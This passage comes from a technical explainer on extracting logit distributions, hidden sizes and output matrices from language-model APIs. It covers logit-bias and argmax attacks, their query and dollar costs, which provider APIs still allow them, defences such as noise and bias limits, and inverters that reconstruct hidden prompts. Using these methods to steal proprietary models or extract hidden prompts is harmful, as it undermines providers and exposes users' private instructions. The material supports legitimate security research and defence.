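| What changes | Likely cause | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither logits nor subspace | No update | Keep the basis |
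| Logits, but not the subspace | New hidden prompt, or retraining that left W alone | Keep the basis |
| A few directions of the subspace | LoRA update of W | Add a few outputs |
| The whole subspace | Full retraining | Collect a new basis |

LoRA is a form of retraining that takes little compute. It adds to W the product of two narrow matrices, one v-by-r and the other r-by-d, where r is small. New outputs are then mixtures of the old columns of W and at most r new ones. Finlayson and colleagues do not give an efficient method for detecting such updates, which they leave to future work. Judging from the algebra, a customer could repair the basis by adding r new full outputs to the old ones, and would then measure d + r log-ratios for each prompt. For r = 16, the repair would require 16 full recoveries instead of 4,096.

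A customer who measures exactly d log-ratios can't tell from them whether the basis is out of date, because the equations have a solution either way. Extra measurements can reveal the problem. In the five-token example, the old basis predicts −0.5 for token 4. If the customer measures −0.1, either the basis is out of date or the measurement is wrong. The 100 extra tokens in the larger set provide 100 such checks. The unbiased query provides a few more without requiring more queries, since it lists the k most likely tokens with their log-probabilities.

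The tracking study detected 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a basis might last about 14 months, or longer if some of those changes don't affect W.

### Fewer queries with argmax access

The calculation doesn't depend on how the customer obtained the d log-ratios, so it also works for an API that returns only the chosen token. Finlayson and colleagues point out that, once the customer has a basis, binary search needs only about d·log2(B/ε) queries per distribution, instead of v·log2(B/ε).

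With B = 100 and a precision of one millionth, that reduces the total from 2.7 million queries to about 109,000. The balanced method, at 3.7 queries per logit, would take about 15,000 instead of 370,000. That is fewer than the reference-token method needs with top-5 access when the customer has no basis.

Solving the equations can magnify errors, so the customer may have to measure the gaps more precisely than usual. With binary search, this takes fairly few extra queries. If errors grow by a factor of 100, the customer needs about seven more queries per token to offset them, or roughly 27,000 in total.

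A customer could collect the basis while an API still combines log-probabilities with logit bias, then keep using it after the provider removes the log-probabilities. The basis stays valid until W changes. Finlayson and colleagues add that one person could publish a basis for everyone else to use.

### Predicting one prompt's outputs from those of others

A mixture of basis outputs describes the distribution at only one position in a text. For example, a customer might find that the distribution after one prompt is a certain mixture of the distributions after 4,096 others. If they then append the same word to all of these prompts, the old multipliers may not fit the new distributions, so the customer has to measure d log-ratios again at each position.

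Golowich, Liu and Shetty investigated whether one set of multipliers can work for many continuations in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (October 2025). They arranged logits in a table with one row per prompt and one column for each combination of a continuation and a next token. The theorem for a single position doesn't limit the rank of this table. Even with d = 1, where one number determines each distribution, a model could in principle assign an unrelated number to every pair of prompt and continuation, and the table could then have as many independent rows as prompts.

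In trained models, the rows were related, and the table's singular values fell steadily. In OLMo-7B, an open model, the i-th value was roughly proportional to i^−0.54. If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions can approximate the table to a given relative error however large it becomes, whereas below 0.5 the number has to grow with the table. The exponent was 0.37 for the smaller OLMo-1B before training, so the pattern comes from training and not just from the network's shape.

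Golowich and colleagues then used the relations between rows to generate text. They approximated the logits for a target prompt from Wikipedia by combining the logits for 40,000 other prompts, choosing the multipliers that fit best over 10,000 continuations. At each of the next 15 positions, they appended the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, combined the resulting logits with the same multipliers and sampled a token. They did this for 50 targets. The distributions stayed closer to the real model's than those from an earlier version of the model or from the same model given only the last five tokens.

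They also tried choosing the multipliers from the first next-token distribution alone, as in the recovery method above. Choosing them this way worked well for the first token but much worse for later ones. The larger set of continuations keeps the multipliers accurate beyond the first position. Using randomly shuffled tokens for the prompts and continuations was less accurate than using ordinary text, but it still beat the comparison methods.

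This doesn't reduce the number of queries for someone who wants to recover distributions. Each generated token requires full logits for 40,000 prompts, and Golowich and colleagues queried the target prompt with all 10,000 continuations to find the multipliers. They expect that a different model could supply the multipliers, and the customer would then never have to send the target prompt to the API, but they haven't tested this. The result is also approximate, while the single-position method is exact apart from rounding and measurement errors.

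In December 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an algorithm can learn an approximate copy of a whole model from full next-token outputs if the table is close enough to low rank. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The proof requires the average error of a rank-d approximation to fall as a high power of 1/d. In OLMo2-1B, they measured the error falling only as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many dimensions.

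## What does a recovery cost in queries and money?

At early-2024 prices, recovering one full distribution from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 25,000 calls and cost about 12 cents. Collecting a whole basis took about 100 million calls and cost a few hundred dollars. Rate limits are therefore often a bigger obstacle than the bill.

### Time and money are separate costs

Carlini and colleagues count both queries and tokens. The number of queries (query cost) determines how long a recovery takes, because most providers cap the queries a customer can make in a given period. The number of tokens the customer sends and receives (token cost) determines the bill.

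OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 nano*, a page about one of the company's cheapest models, lists caps ranging from 500 calls a minute in the lowest paid tier to 30,000 in the highest. Customers move up tiers as they spend more. OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for October 2026, but its page for a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists similar caps, from 500 in the first tier to 10,000 in the fourth. At these rates, the reference-token method with k = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000 would take the following times.

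| Calls per minute | One distribution (25,000 calls) | A basis of 4,096 distributions (102.4 million calls) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 minutes | 142 days |
| 5,000 | 5 minutes | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 2.5 minutes | 7 days |
| 30,000 | 50 seconds | 2.4 days |

GPT-4.1 nano's lowest tier was also capped at 10,000 calls a day. Under that cap, recovering a single distribution takes until the third day, and recovering a basis takes 28 years.

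The table assumes that the customer sends many calls at once. With the reference-token method, the customer can send all 25,000 calls together once the reference token is known, because the biases in one call don't depend on the replies to the others. In a binary search, each bias depends on the previous reply, so the customer can search for many tokens side by side but still has to wait for about 27 rounds of replies. This matters most to customers who want the discount for delayed processing. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists most models at half price when the customer submits requests as a batch and collects the answers later. The reference-token method needs two such batches, one to find the reference tokens and one for everything else, while a binary search needs about 27 in a row.

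The smallest possible call has one token of input and one of output. With top-5 access it yields four logits, so each logit costs half a token. But Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every call. If Δ is the overhead, the token cost per logit is

(2 + Δ) / 4

which for Δ = 7 is 2.25 tokens, or 4.5 times as much as without overhead.

A long prompt has the same effect on a larger scale, because the customer pays for it again in every call. OpenAI lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, 25,000 calls cost about $0.14 with a one-token prompt and $12.63 with a 1,000-token prompt. The estimates that follow all use very short prompts, so they are far too low for someone who wants the distribution after a real document or a long set of instructions. Providers discount recently processed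 input for some newer models, which would reduce the difference.

### Checking the published estimates

Finlayson and colleagues estimate costs for an API like GPT-3.5 Turbo's, with a vocabulary of 100,000, a hidden size of 4,096 and top-5 access. They give the number of calls per distribution and the price of a whole basis, but not the price of a call. The reference-token method needs 25,000 calls per distribution, so a basis of 4,096 distributions takes 102.4 million calls. They put the price of that basis at $512, which works out to $0.000005 per call. Their other three basis prices give the same result.

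This price matches seven input tokens and one output token at GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates: 7 × $0.0000005 + $0.0000015 = $0.000005. Carlini's group counts seven tokens of overhead and one token of prompt, which raises the price by 10 percent, to $0.0000055. The difference is small for an estimate of this kind, so the table below uses the lower price. The costs of one distribution and the corrected line for binary search are new calculations.

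| Method | Calls per distribution | Cost of one distribution | Cost of a basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| k per query | 20,000 | $0.10 | $410 |
| Reference token | 25,000 | $0.125 | $512 |
| Inconsistent API with four copies | 133,000 | $0.67 | $2,724 |
| Binary search, as published | 800,000 | $4.00 | $16,384 |
| Binary search, corrected | 2.7 million | $13.50 | $55,300 |
| Any distribution once the basis is known | about 800 | $0.004 | Not applicable |

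The method in the first line is cheaper in theory than the one in the second, but at the 0.64 queries per logit that Carlini and colleagues measured, recovering a distribution takes 64,000 calls and costs $0.32, more than twice as much as with the reference-token method.

The published figure for binary search is too low. Finlayson and colleagues give the number of calls as v·log(B/ε), where v is the vocabulary size, B is 100 and the precision ε is one millionth. The base-10 logarithm of B/ε, or 10⁸, is 8, which gives their 800,000 calls. But binary search needs the base-2 logarithm, which gives 27 queries per token and 2.7 million in total. A customer who stopped after eight queries per token would know each gap only to within an interval of width 0.39. Taking the midpoint could leave a token's probability off by more than 20 percent relative to the top token's.

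Argmax access can cost less than the corrected figure, though, because binary search is not the best method. The balanced method recovers one distribution in 370,000 calls for $1.85, and a basis for about $7,600. The published $16,384 is therefore too low for binary search but higher than the price of the balanced method.

The 800 calls in the last line come from dividing the hidden size by k (4,096 / 5 ≈ 819), which assumes the k-per-query method. The reference-token method takes 1,025 calls and costs about half a cent. If the API has four inconsistent copies and the customer waits for replies from one of them, the count rises to about 5,460 calls and the cost to 2.7 cents.

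For the paper's largest experiment, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 distributions from GPT-3.5 Turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024. At 133,000 calls each, full distributions would have taken about 800 million calls, or 29,000 a minute around the clock, and cost about $4,000. The paper describes a shortcut for customers who want only the hidden size, which measures about as many tokens per prompt as there are prompts. With 6,000 of each, the shortcut would take 48 million calls, or about 1,750 a minute, and cost $240. These figures fit both ordinary rate limits and the abstract's statement that a customer can learn a lot about GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000.

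### When a basis pays for itself

If the customer wants the 4,096 distributions in a basis anyway, the basis requires no extra calls. Each distribution after those takes 1,025 calls instead of 25,000.

| Distributions wanted | Cost without a basis | Cost with a basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12.50 | $512 |
| 4,096 | $512 | $512 |
| 10,000 | $1,250 | $542 |
| 100,000 | $12,500 | $1,004 |

The basis takes longer to break even if the customer has no use for the distributions in it. Each later distribution saves 23,975 calls, so it takes 4,272 later distributions to offset the 102.4 million calls used to build the basis. If all prompts have the same length, the basis then pays for itself only slightly later.

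For a customer who studies long documents or conversations, the basis pays for itself after dozens of distributions rather than thousands. The output subspace is the same for every prompt, so the customer can collect the basis with one-token prompts and use it for long ones. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's token prices, including overhead, such a basis costs $563. Recovering the distribution after a 1,000-token prompt costs $12.63 without the basis and $0.52 with it, so the customer recoups the $563 after 47 prompts.

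Sharing the cost of a basis among several customers doesn't change the total number of distributions needed for it to save money. Ten people who each want 100 distributions after short prompts would pay $125 in total without a basis, much less than the $512 it costs to collect one. But if somebody has already published a basis for the model, a new customer saves 96 percent starting with the first distribution.

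The saving is largest for customers with argmax access, because full recovery is expensive for them. With a basis, the balanced method's 15,000 calls cost 8 cents per distribution instead of $1.85, or somewhat more if the customer needs extra precision.

### Reading several positions in one call

A call that generates only one token returns one list of log-probabilities. OpenAI's API formerly also returned log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens, so one call with a long prompt could reveal the next-token distribution after each token of the prompt. OpenAI removed the combination of settings that allowed this in 2023. Carlini and colleagues found a substitute that uses generated tokens instead, by making the model repeat a single token.

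The customer picks a token x and gives it a large bias B. Four other tokens get a smaller bias B′. If B is large enough, x wins at every position, and the model generates x over and over. If B′ is also large enough, the four other tokens fill the rest of the top-5 list each time. One call that generates m tokens then reveals four gaps at each of m positions: after the original prompt, after the prompt plus one x, after the prompt plus two, and so on. Because x serves as the reference token and has a bias of its own, the formula for a gap becomes

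z_i − z_x = y_i − y_x + B − B′

The toy model has logits of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "the", 0 for "a" and −2 for "fish", and the API lists the top two tokens. The customer adds 10 to "the" and 6 to "fish", which raises them to 11 and 4. The API generates "the" and lists it at −0.001, with "fish" at −7.001. Removing the biases from this gap of −7 gives −7 + 10 − 6 = −3, which matches the original logit difference, −2 − 1. The model then continues from "The capital of France is the" with the same biases, and the next list gives the gap between the same two tokens for the longer text.

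The biases have to work at all m positions, even though the logits change from one to the next. With B = 100 and B′ = 50, x ranks first if its original logit is less than 50 below that of each of the four other tokens and less than 100 below that of every unbiased token. The four others appear in the list if their original logits are each less than 50 below that of the most likely unbiased token.

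Each call yields 4m logits, so the method needs 1/(4m) calls per logit. A call contains one prompt token and m generated tokens, so the method uses (1 + m)/(4m) tokens per logit, or (1 + m + Δ)/(4m) if each call has Δ overhead tokens. For m = 1, both formulas match the ordinary method. The table applies them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, assuming seven overhead tokens per call, and gives averages per distribution.

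| Positions per call (m) | Calls per distribution | Tokens per logit, no overhead | Tokens per logit, with overhead | Cost per distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 0.50 | 2.25 | $0.138 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.28 | 0.45 | $0.048 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.27 | $0.039 |

The number of calls keeps falling as m grows, but the cost soon levels off. Spreading the prompt and the overhead over more positions saves input tokens, but each position still needs one output token, which costs three times as much as an input token. The cost therefore can't fall below 3.75 cents per distribution. The method mostly saves time. With m = 100, a basis takes about a million calls, which a customer limited to 500 calls a minute could send in 34 hours instead of 142 days.

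It doesn't help someone who wants the distribution after one particular prompt, because that prompt is only the first of the m positions and covering the vocabulary still takes 25,000 calls. The other positions all follow a run of repeated tokens, which is odd text to study but may be good enough for a basis. A very large m could still cause trouble, because the hidden vector after 100 copies of a token may be almost the same as after 99, and nearly identical distributions make a poor basis. A customer could check the singular values and switch to a new prompt or a new x when more copies add little.

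### What the 2024 experiments cost

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024. They appear to have used the repeated-token version of the attack, since they refer to its "improved" form. Measuring a model's hidden size required log-probabilities for only part of the vocabulary, but copying its output matrix required about as many full distributions as a basis contains. The cost of copying the matrix is therefore a good guide to the cost of collecting a basis.

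| Model | Hidden size: queries | Hidden size: cost | Output matrix: queries | Output matrix: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | under 4 million | $2 | under 4 million | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million | $2,000 (estimate) |
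| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million | $8,000 (estimate) |

The group extracted the output matrices of ada and babbage only. For security reasons, they did not extract the other three, and instead estimated the cost from each model's size. The query limit for babbage-002's matrix is probably a misprint for 40 million, because it is no higher than the limit for finding the hidden size, even though recovering the matrix costs six times as much.

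Recovery costs four times as much for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 as for the GPT-3.5 instruct model, with the same limit on queries. Token prices don't explain the difference, because OpenAI lists gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 at $1.00 per million input tokens and the instruct model at $1.50, with output at $2.00 for both. Token overhead may explain part of it. If the instruct model adds no tokens to the prompt, its smallest call costs $0.0000035, while a chat call with seven extra tokens costs $0.00001, almost three times as much. Reading many positions per call would narrow that gap, so there were probably other causes too, such as a different hidden size or more repeated calls.

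Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of $512 for a basis is much lower than the estimates of $2,000 and $8,000, but it assumes a hidden size of 4,096 and an API that always returns the same numbers. For an inconsistent API, which is what they found at OpenAI, their estimate is $2,724. The two groups therefore roughly agree that a basis for a GPT-3.5 model cost single-digit thousands of dollars in early 2024.

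All these amounts are historical, because OpenAI has since changed its API and retired the models. It announced shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 23 October 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version that Finlayson's team queried.

### The same calculation at a current price

Prices for small models have fallen since then, and the largest k has risen from 5 to 20. GPT-4o mini, which had no shutdown date in OpenAI's reference page in October 2026, costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Assuming the same seven tokens of overhead, the smallest call costs

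8 × $0.00000015 + $0.0000006 = $0.0000018

With k = 20, the reference-token method covers 19 new tokens per call, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 5,260 calls. One distribution would cost slightly less than one cent, compared with 14 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo at k = 5. Most of the reduction comes from the longer list, which cuts calls by a factor of 4.75, and the lower price cuts the cost by a further factor of three. A basis of 4,096 distributions would take 21.6 million calls and cost $39, or about $19 with the batch discount. Once the basis is known, each further distribution would take about 217 calls and cost 0.04 cents.

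These figures hold only for an API whose returned log-probabilities reflect the bias. OpenAI's no longer do, so the figures estimate the cost at a provider with similar prices and the older behaviour. They also use the vocabulary and hidden size from the earlier examples. GPT-4o models have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, which would double the cost of a distribution to about two cents, and OpenAI hasn't published their hidden size.

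If the API returns only the chosen token but still applies the bias to that choice, the balanced method would take 370,000 calls and cost $0.67 per distribution for a vocabulary of 100,000. Recovering a basis would take 1.5 billion calls and cost about $2,700. At 10,000 calls a minute, that would take 105 days, and the provider could change the model in that time.

The most capable models are much more expensive. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the same smallest call would cost $0.000104, 58 times as much as with GPT-4o mini. With k = 20 and the older API behaviour, recovering one distribution would cost $0.55, and recovering a basis of 4,096 distributions would cost about $2,240. A model that reasons before answering would cost even more if the customer had to pay for the reasoning in every call.

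## Which APIs still allow recovery, and which defences work?

OpenAI's API no longer allows the recovery methods that need fewer queries, which use log-probabilities that reflect the user's logit bias. For some models, it probably still allows the methods that take more queries but need only the chosen token. Some servers for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, allow both. Removing logit bias stops all practical recovery, but customers then lose a feature they use for other purposes.

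### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

Carlini and colleagues report that, after the disclosure, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top log-probabilities. In their post, they describe Google's change only as a limit on combining logit bias with log-probabilities.

In the toy model, a customer with top-2 access who adds 10 to the logit of "fish" now gets −0.18 for "Paris" and −2.18 for "the", the same values as without the bias. This defeats the reference-token method, the k-per-query formula and the general system of equations. It also defeats the method that lowers one token's logit by 1, because the top token's log-probability no longer changes.

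The argmax methods still work at temperature zero, because the bias still influences which token the API chooses. Finlayson and colleagues think OpenAI was relying on these methods being inefficient, but they argue that a basis makes them affordable, and that one person can collect it for everyone.

But the change made that basis much harder to collect. A basis from before March 2024 fits only models from that time, and in its October 2026 model list, OpenAI gave every chat model of that age a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 or earlier. For newer models, a customer has to build the basis from argmax replies. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, this would cost about $5,500 at GPT-4o mini's prices but take seven months at 10,000 calls a minute. The reply by Finlayson and colleagues is therefore right about cost, but few customers could wait seven months.

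### Why the order of operations matters

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can compute log-probabilities before or after it adds the bias. vLLM runs the model to obtain logits and then applies a series of adjustments called logits processors. Logit bias is one of them, and vLLM's code documentation describes it as able to change the outcome of argmax. According to an answer on vLLM's forum, *How to get probs directly*, the server computes log-probabilities from the raw logits, before such adjustments. In this order the top-k methods fail, as they do at OpenAI.

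The operator can also choose the opposite order. vLLM has a mode called "processed_logprobs" that returns the values after all the adjustments. Its developers extended the mode for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that may need the final probabilities. A customer of such a server can use the reference-token method again. If the server divides the logits by a temperature T after adding the bias, the formula becomes

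z_i − z_R = T(y_i − y_R) − B

With T = 2 and a bias of 10 on "fish", the returned log-probability of "fish" is 2.5 above that of "Paris". Doubling this and subtracting 10 gives −5, the true gap. The customer should also turn off any setting that removes unlikely tokens, since it could remove the reference token.

Computing the log-probabilities before applying the bias leaves another way to recover the distribution. In OpenAI's reply format, which many other servers copy, the API reports the log-probability of the chosen token as well as the list of the most likely ones. If the server adds 100 to the logit of "fish", chooses "fish" and reports the log-probability it computed before the bias, the reply contains the true value, −5.18, which needs no correction. This takes one call per token, or 100,000 for the example vocabulary, compared with 370,000 for the balanced argmax method. With a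 basis, about 4,100 calls are enough.

vLLM's usual order should allow this direct reading if the reply includes the chosen token's value. A provider can prevent it by hiding the value whenever the chosen token is outside the top k. A contributor to OpenAI's forum, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, states that OpenAI does this for tokens below the top 20.

| What the server does | Top-k methods | Direct reading of a forced token | Argmax methods |
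|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the bias, then computes log-probabilities | Work | Fails, because the value includes the bias | Work |
| Computes log-probabilities first and always reports the chosen token's value | Fail | Works | Work |
| Computes log-probabilities first and hides values outside the top k | Fail | Fails | Work |
| Rejects requests that combine bias and log-probabilities | Fail | Fails | Work |
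| Accepts no bias | Fail | Fails | Fail |

### What the providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI's rules on log-probabilities now depend on whether a model reasons, meaning it writes hidden intermediate text before its answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told customers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request with reasoning switched on. Customers can switch reasoning off and then request log-probabilities with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they can't switch it off with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

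The guide's list of settings to remove doesn't include logit bias. OpenAI's API reference still lists the setting but doesn't specify which reasoning models accept it. Even if a reasoning model accepted a bias, the argmax methods would recover little, because the customer can't set the temperature to zero and each call may produce different hidden text before the answer. The first word of each answer would then come from a different distribution.

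Users report that the APIs don't always behave as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reports that requests for GPT-5.2's log-probabilities began failing even with reasoning off. Another found that GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but an empty list of alternatives. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user tested the settings of gpt-5-chat-latest one by one and found that it accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities, which amounts to argmax access with bias. OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for July 2026.

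The evidence for Google is older. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin posted an error from a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support log-probabilities. Google must have offered them another way, because Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash's log-probabilities to infer its number format. Anthropic had never offered logit bias by March 2024, when Carlini and colleagues published their post, so the attack didn't work on its API.

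Weights & Biases, which hosts open-weight models, lists logit bias and top log-probabilities among its API's accepted settings, without giving a range for either. The list also doesn't specify whether the API applies the bias before or after computing the log-probabilities, but a customer can find out with one biased query.

| Interface | Date of evidence | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Recovery |
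|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | October–November 2026 | Up to 20 in the general reference | −100 to 100 in the general reference | Argmax methods |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | November 2026 | Allowed, up to 20 in the general reference | Not confirmed for these models | Argmax methods, if the model accepts a bias |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the three models above with reasoning on | November 2026 | No | Not confirmed | No practical method known |
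| Google: Gemini through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Undated, for Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | Not confirmed | No method without a bias |
| Anthropic | March 2024 | Not confirmed | No | No practical method known |
| Weights & Biases: open-weight models | Undated | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes, range not stated | Depends on the order of operations |
| vLLM on an operator's own server | Undated | Yes, before or after the bias | Yes | Top-k methods in the processed mode, argmax methods in both |

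Recovery is easiest on the last two kinds of interface, but customers need it least there because they can run an open-weight model themselves. They might still use it to check that a host is serving the model it advertises, or to study a private version that someone has retrained. The published output matrix W already provides the basis in the first case, and in the second if the retraining did not change W.

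### Defences that restrict the API

**Removing logit bias** blocks every method that Finlayson and colleagues know of for recovering full outputs. Carlini and colleagues warn that an unrestricted temperature setting could also leak logits. A very high temperature makes all tokens almost equally likely, so a customer could count how often each one appears and estimate the logits from those frequencies. But the frequencies would differ so little that the customer would need many samples. At a temperature of 20, measuring every logit gap to within about 0.1 would take about 4 billion samples for a vocabulary of 100,000. OpenAI caps the temperature at 2, where rare tokens still seldom appear.

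Restricting logit bias hurts customers who use it legitimately. Carlini and colleagues mention two such uses, controlling the form of an answer and imitating the effect of retraining. For example, in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) compute one fixed bias for each token in the vocabulary and add these biases at every step of generation. This improved models' scores on mathematical and reasoning tests without changing their weights.

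**A block-list.** The provider could let customers ban tokens but not raise or lower their scores. This keeps one common use of logit bias, and Carlini and colleagues write that it would still prevent their attack. That is true only if blocking doesn't affect the returned log-probabilities. A ban is a bias of minus infinity, and their own method for a bias of −1 works with any negative bias. For a ban on token t, it becomes

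p_t = 1 − exp(y_top − y′_top)

When the customer bans "fish", the log-probability of "Paris" rises from −0.17552 to −0.16985, and the formula gives 0.00565, the correct probability.

This reading is imprecise for rare tokens, but a long block-list allows a more precise one. The customer bans all the tokens seen so far except the least likely, which serves as the reference for the next k − 1. In the toy model with k = 2, "the" is 2 below "Paris", "a" is 1 below "the", and "fish" is 2 below "a", so "fish" is 5 below "Paris". A limit of 300 banned tokens would stop this at roughly the 320 most likely tokens for k = 20. If the API returns no log-probabilities, or computes them before blocking, the chosen tokens reveal only their order, not the gaps between them.

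One defence is to forbid customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when a customer can combine the two, though their measured query counts imply a factor of about 15. The ban would have little effect on honest customers. For example, the method by Cohen and colleagues uses the probabilities of sampled tokens to compute its biases, but it gets those probabilities from the model before adding any bias, so it never needs both features in the same call.

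Slowing recovery may be enough for a provider that replaces its models every few months, since a customer might not finish building an argmax basis before the model is replaced. The restriction protects a single distribution much less, because recovering one still costs less than a dollar at GPT-4o mini's prices.

A provider could allow too few biased queries about each new prompt to recover its distribution, which requires about d log-ratios even with a basis. For top-5 access, Carlini and colleagues suggest a limit of one fifth of some chosen hidden size, which is 819 queries for a size of 4,096. With k = 20, the limit would have to be about 205. The provider can't use the model's real hidden size, because customers could discover the limit and calculate the size from it.

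The restriction is mathematically sound but hard to enforce. A customer can open many accounts, so the provider has to keep a shared record of everybody's prompts, which creates a privacy risk. The record also has to include text that the model generates. Otherwise a customer could send a prompt without its last token, use a bias to make the model generate that token, and read the log-probabilities at the next position. The server would record a different prompt even though the model had processed the same text.

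**Detecting suspicious queries.** A full recovery is conspicuous because the attacker sends the same prompt thousands of times, with biases on unrelated tokens, and requests only one token of output each time. Carlini and colleagues caution that attackers have often evaded earlier detection systems for machine-learning APIs. Monitoring is probably most useful against someone collecting a basis, who needs millions of calls. A customer who already has a basis can recover a distribution in a few hundred calls, which are easier to spread over several accounts or mix with ordinary traffic.

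### Defences that change the model's outputs

Adding random noise to the logits makes the recovered values less accurate, but it also makes the model less useful. Carlini and colleagues added noise to logits they had already recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then extracted the output matrix again. The error in the matrix grew with the noise. They describe the experiments as preliminary and don't identify a noise level that would protect a model without harming its answers.

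They assumed that repeating a prompt would produce the same noise. A customer could average away noise that changed with every reply. Fixed noise prevents this, but the customer can still recover the noisy distribution exactly, which is the one the API uses to choose tokens. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each logit, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is typically about 14 percent off. The noise disrupts recovery with a basis more, because independent noise on every logit moves the outputs out of the d-dimensional subspace, and the customer can't calculate the noise on unmeasured tokens from the measured ones.

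Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, doesn't have this effect. Carlini and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and found the same hidden size with the same number of queries each time. Rounding the weights may change the entries of W slightly, but W still has only d columns.

A provider can also make the hidden size look larger than it is. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's output matrix, at right angles to the existing ones, and fed them random numbers in place of real hidden values. The extra columns were too weak to change the model's predictions noticeably but strong enough to appear in the measurement, so a model with 768 dimensions seemed to have 1,024. This hides the true size from a competitor, but someone who wants distributions can treat the false dimensions like real ones, which requires one third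 more basis outputs and measurements. If the random numbers change with every call, the replies also become slightly inconsistent.

The most thorough change is to remove the output layer's rank limit. Carlini and colleagues propose splitting the last layer in two, with a non-linear step between the parts and a middle layer wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second part alone would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million in an ordinary output matrix with d = 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs without the limit, including models that read and write bytes. The provider would have to train a new model, but might also solve other problems of large vocabularies.

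These designs conceal the model's hidden size and stop a customer from using a small basis to fill in a large vocabulary, but they don't prevent a customer from recovering a single distribution, because the reference-token method doesn't use the rank limit. A byte has only 256 possible values, so if the API combined logit bias with log-probabilities, a customer with k = 20 could recover a byte model's whole next-byte distribution in 15 calls.

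## When is less than the full distribution enough?

Most tasks for which researchers have recovered full distributions need far fewer numbers. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, about 4,100 probabilities are as useful as the full list for guessing a hidden prompt or identifying the model. Researchers can test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy using a single reply per question, without any probabilities.

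### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Morris and colleagues reconstruct prompts with an inverter, a second language model trained on pairs of prompts and next-token distributions. To find out which parts of the distribution the inverter uses, they kept only K of Llama-2 7B's 32,000 probabilities and replaced the rest with the average value. They kept the K largest, the K smallest or K chosen at random, for values of K from 1 to 32,000. The largest probabilities helped most, and the smallest were only slightly more useful than a random selection. In all three cases, reconstruction stayed poor until almost the whole distribution was included.

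This test shows what the inverter needed as input, which can be much more than a customer has to measure. Llama-2 7B has a hidden size of 4,096, so by the low-rank theorem, 4,097 of its probabilities, or 13 percent, normally determine all the others. A random selection of that size already contained the information, but the inverter couldn't use it. An inverter trained on complete distributions may fail when most of its input consists of averages.

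*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (June 2025) introduces PILS, a method whose inverter takes the shorter list directly. PILS measures the log-ratios of the same d or so tokens for every prompt. These log-ratios are the hidden vector h multiplied by a fixed d-by-d matrix. If that matrix is invertible, the list determines h, which determines every other logit, so the list keeps all the information in the full distribution. The customer doesn't need to know the matrix or collect a basis, because the inverter is trained on examples in the same form. But the tokens must be the same for every prompt, so the 20 most likely tokens in an ordinary reply can't be used instead.

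For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of log-probabilities per position from 100,277 to about 4,600. PILS uses the saving to record log-ratios at several steps as the model generates text, because a model often repeats or paraphrases parts of its prompt later in the answer. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only after the model had generated "fear".

The table compares exact recoveries of prompts to Llama 2 Chat. The first set of prompts resembles the training data, while the code prompts come from a different collection. The second column gives the approximate number of probabilities each method uses per hidden prompt.

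| Method | Probabilities used | Prompts like the training data | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris's inverter, 1 position | 32,000 | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| PILS, 1 position | 4,200 | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| Morris's inverter, adapted to Llama 2 Chat | 32,000 | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Inverter that reads only the model's text | 0 | 21.1% | 16.9% |
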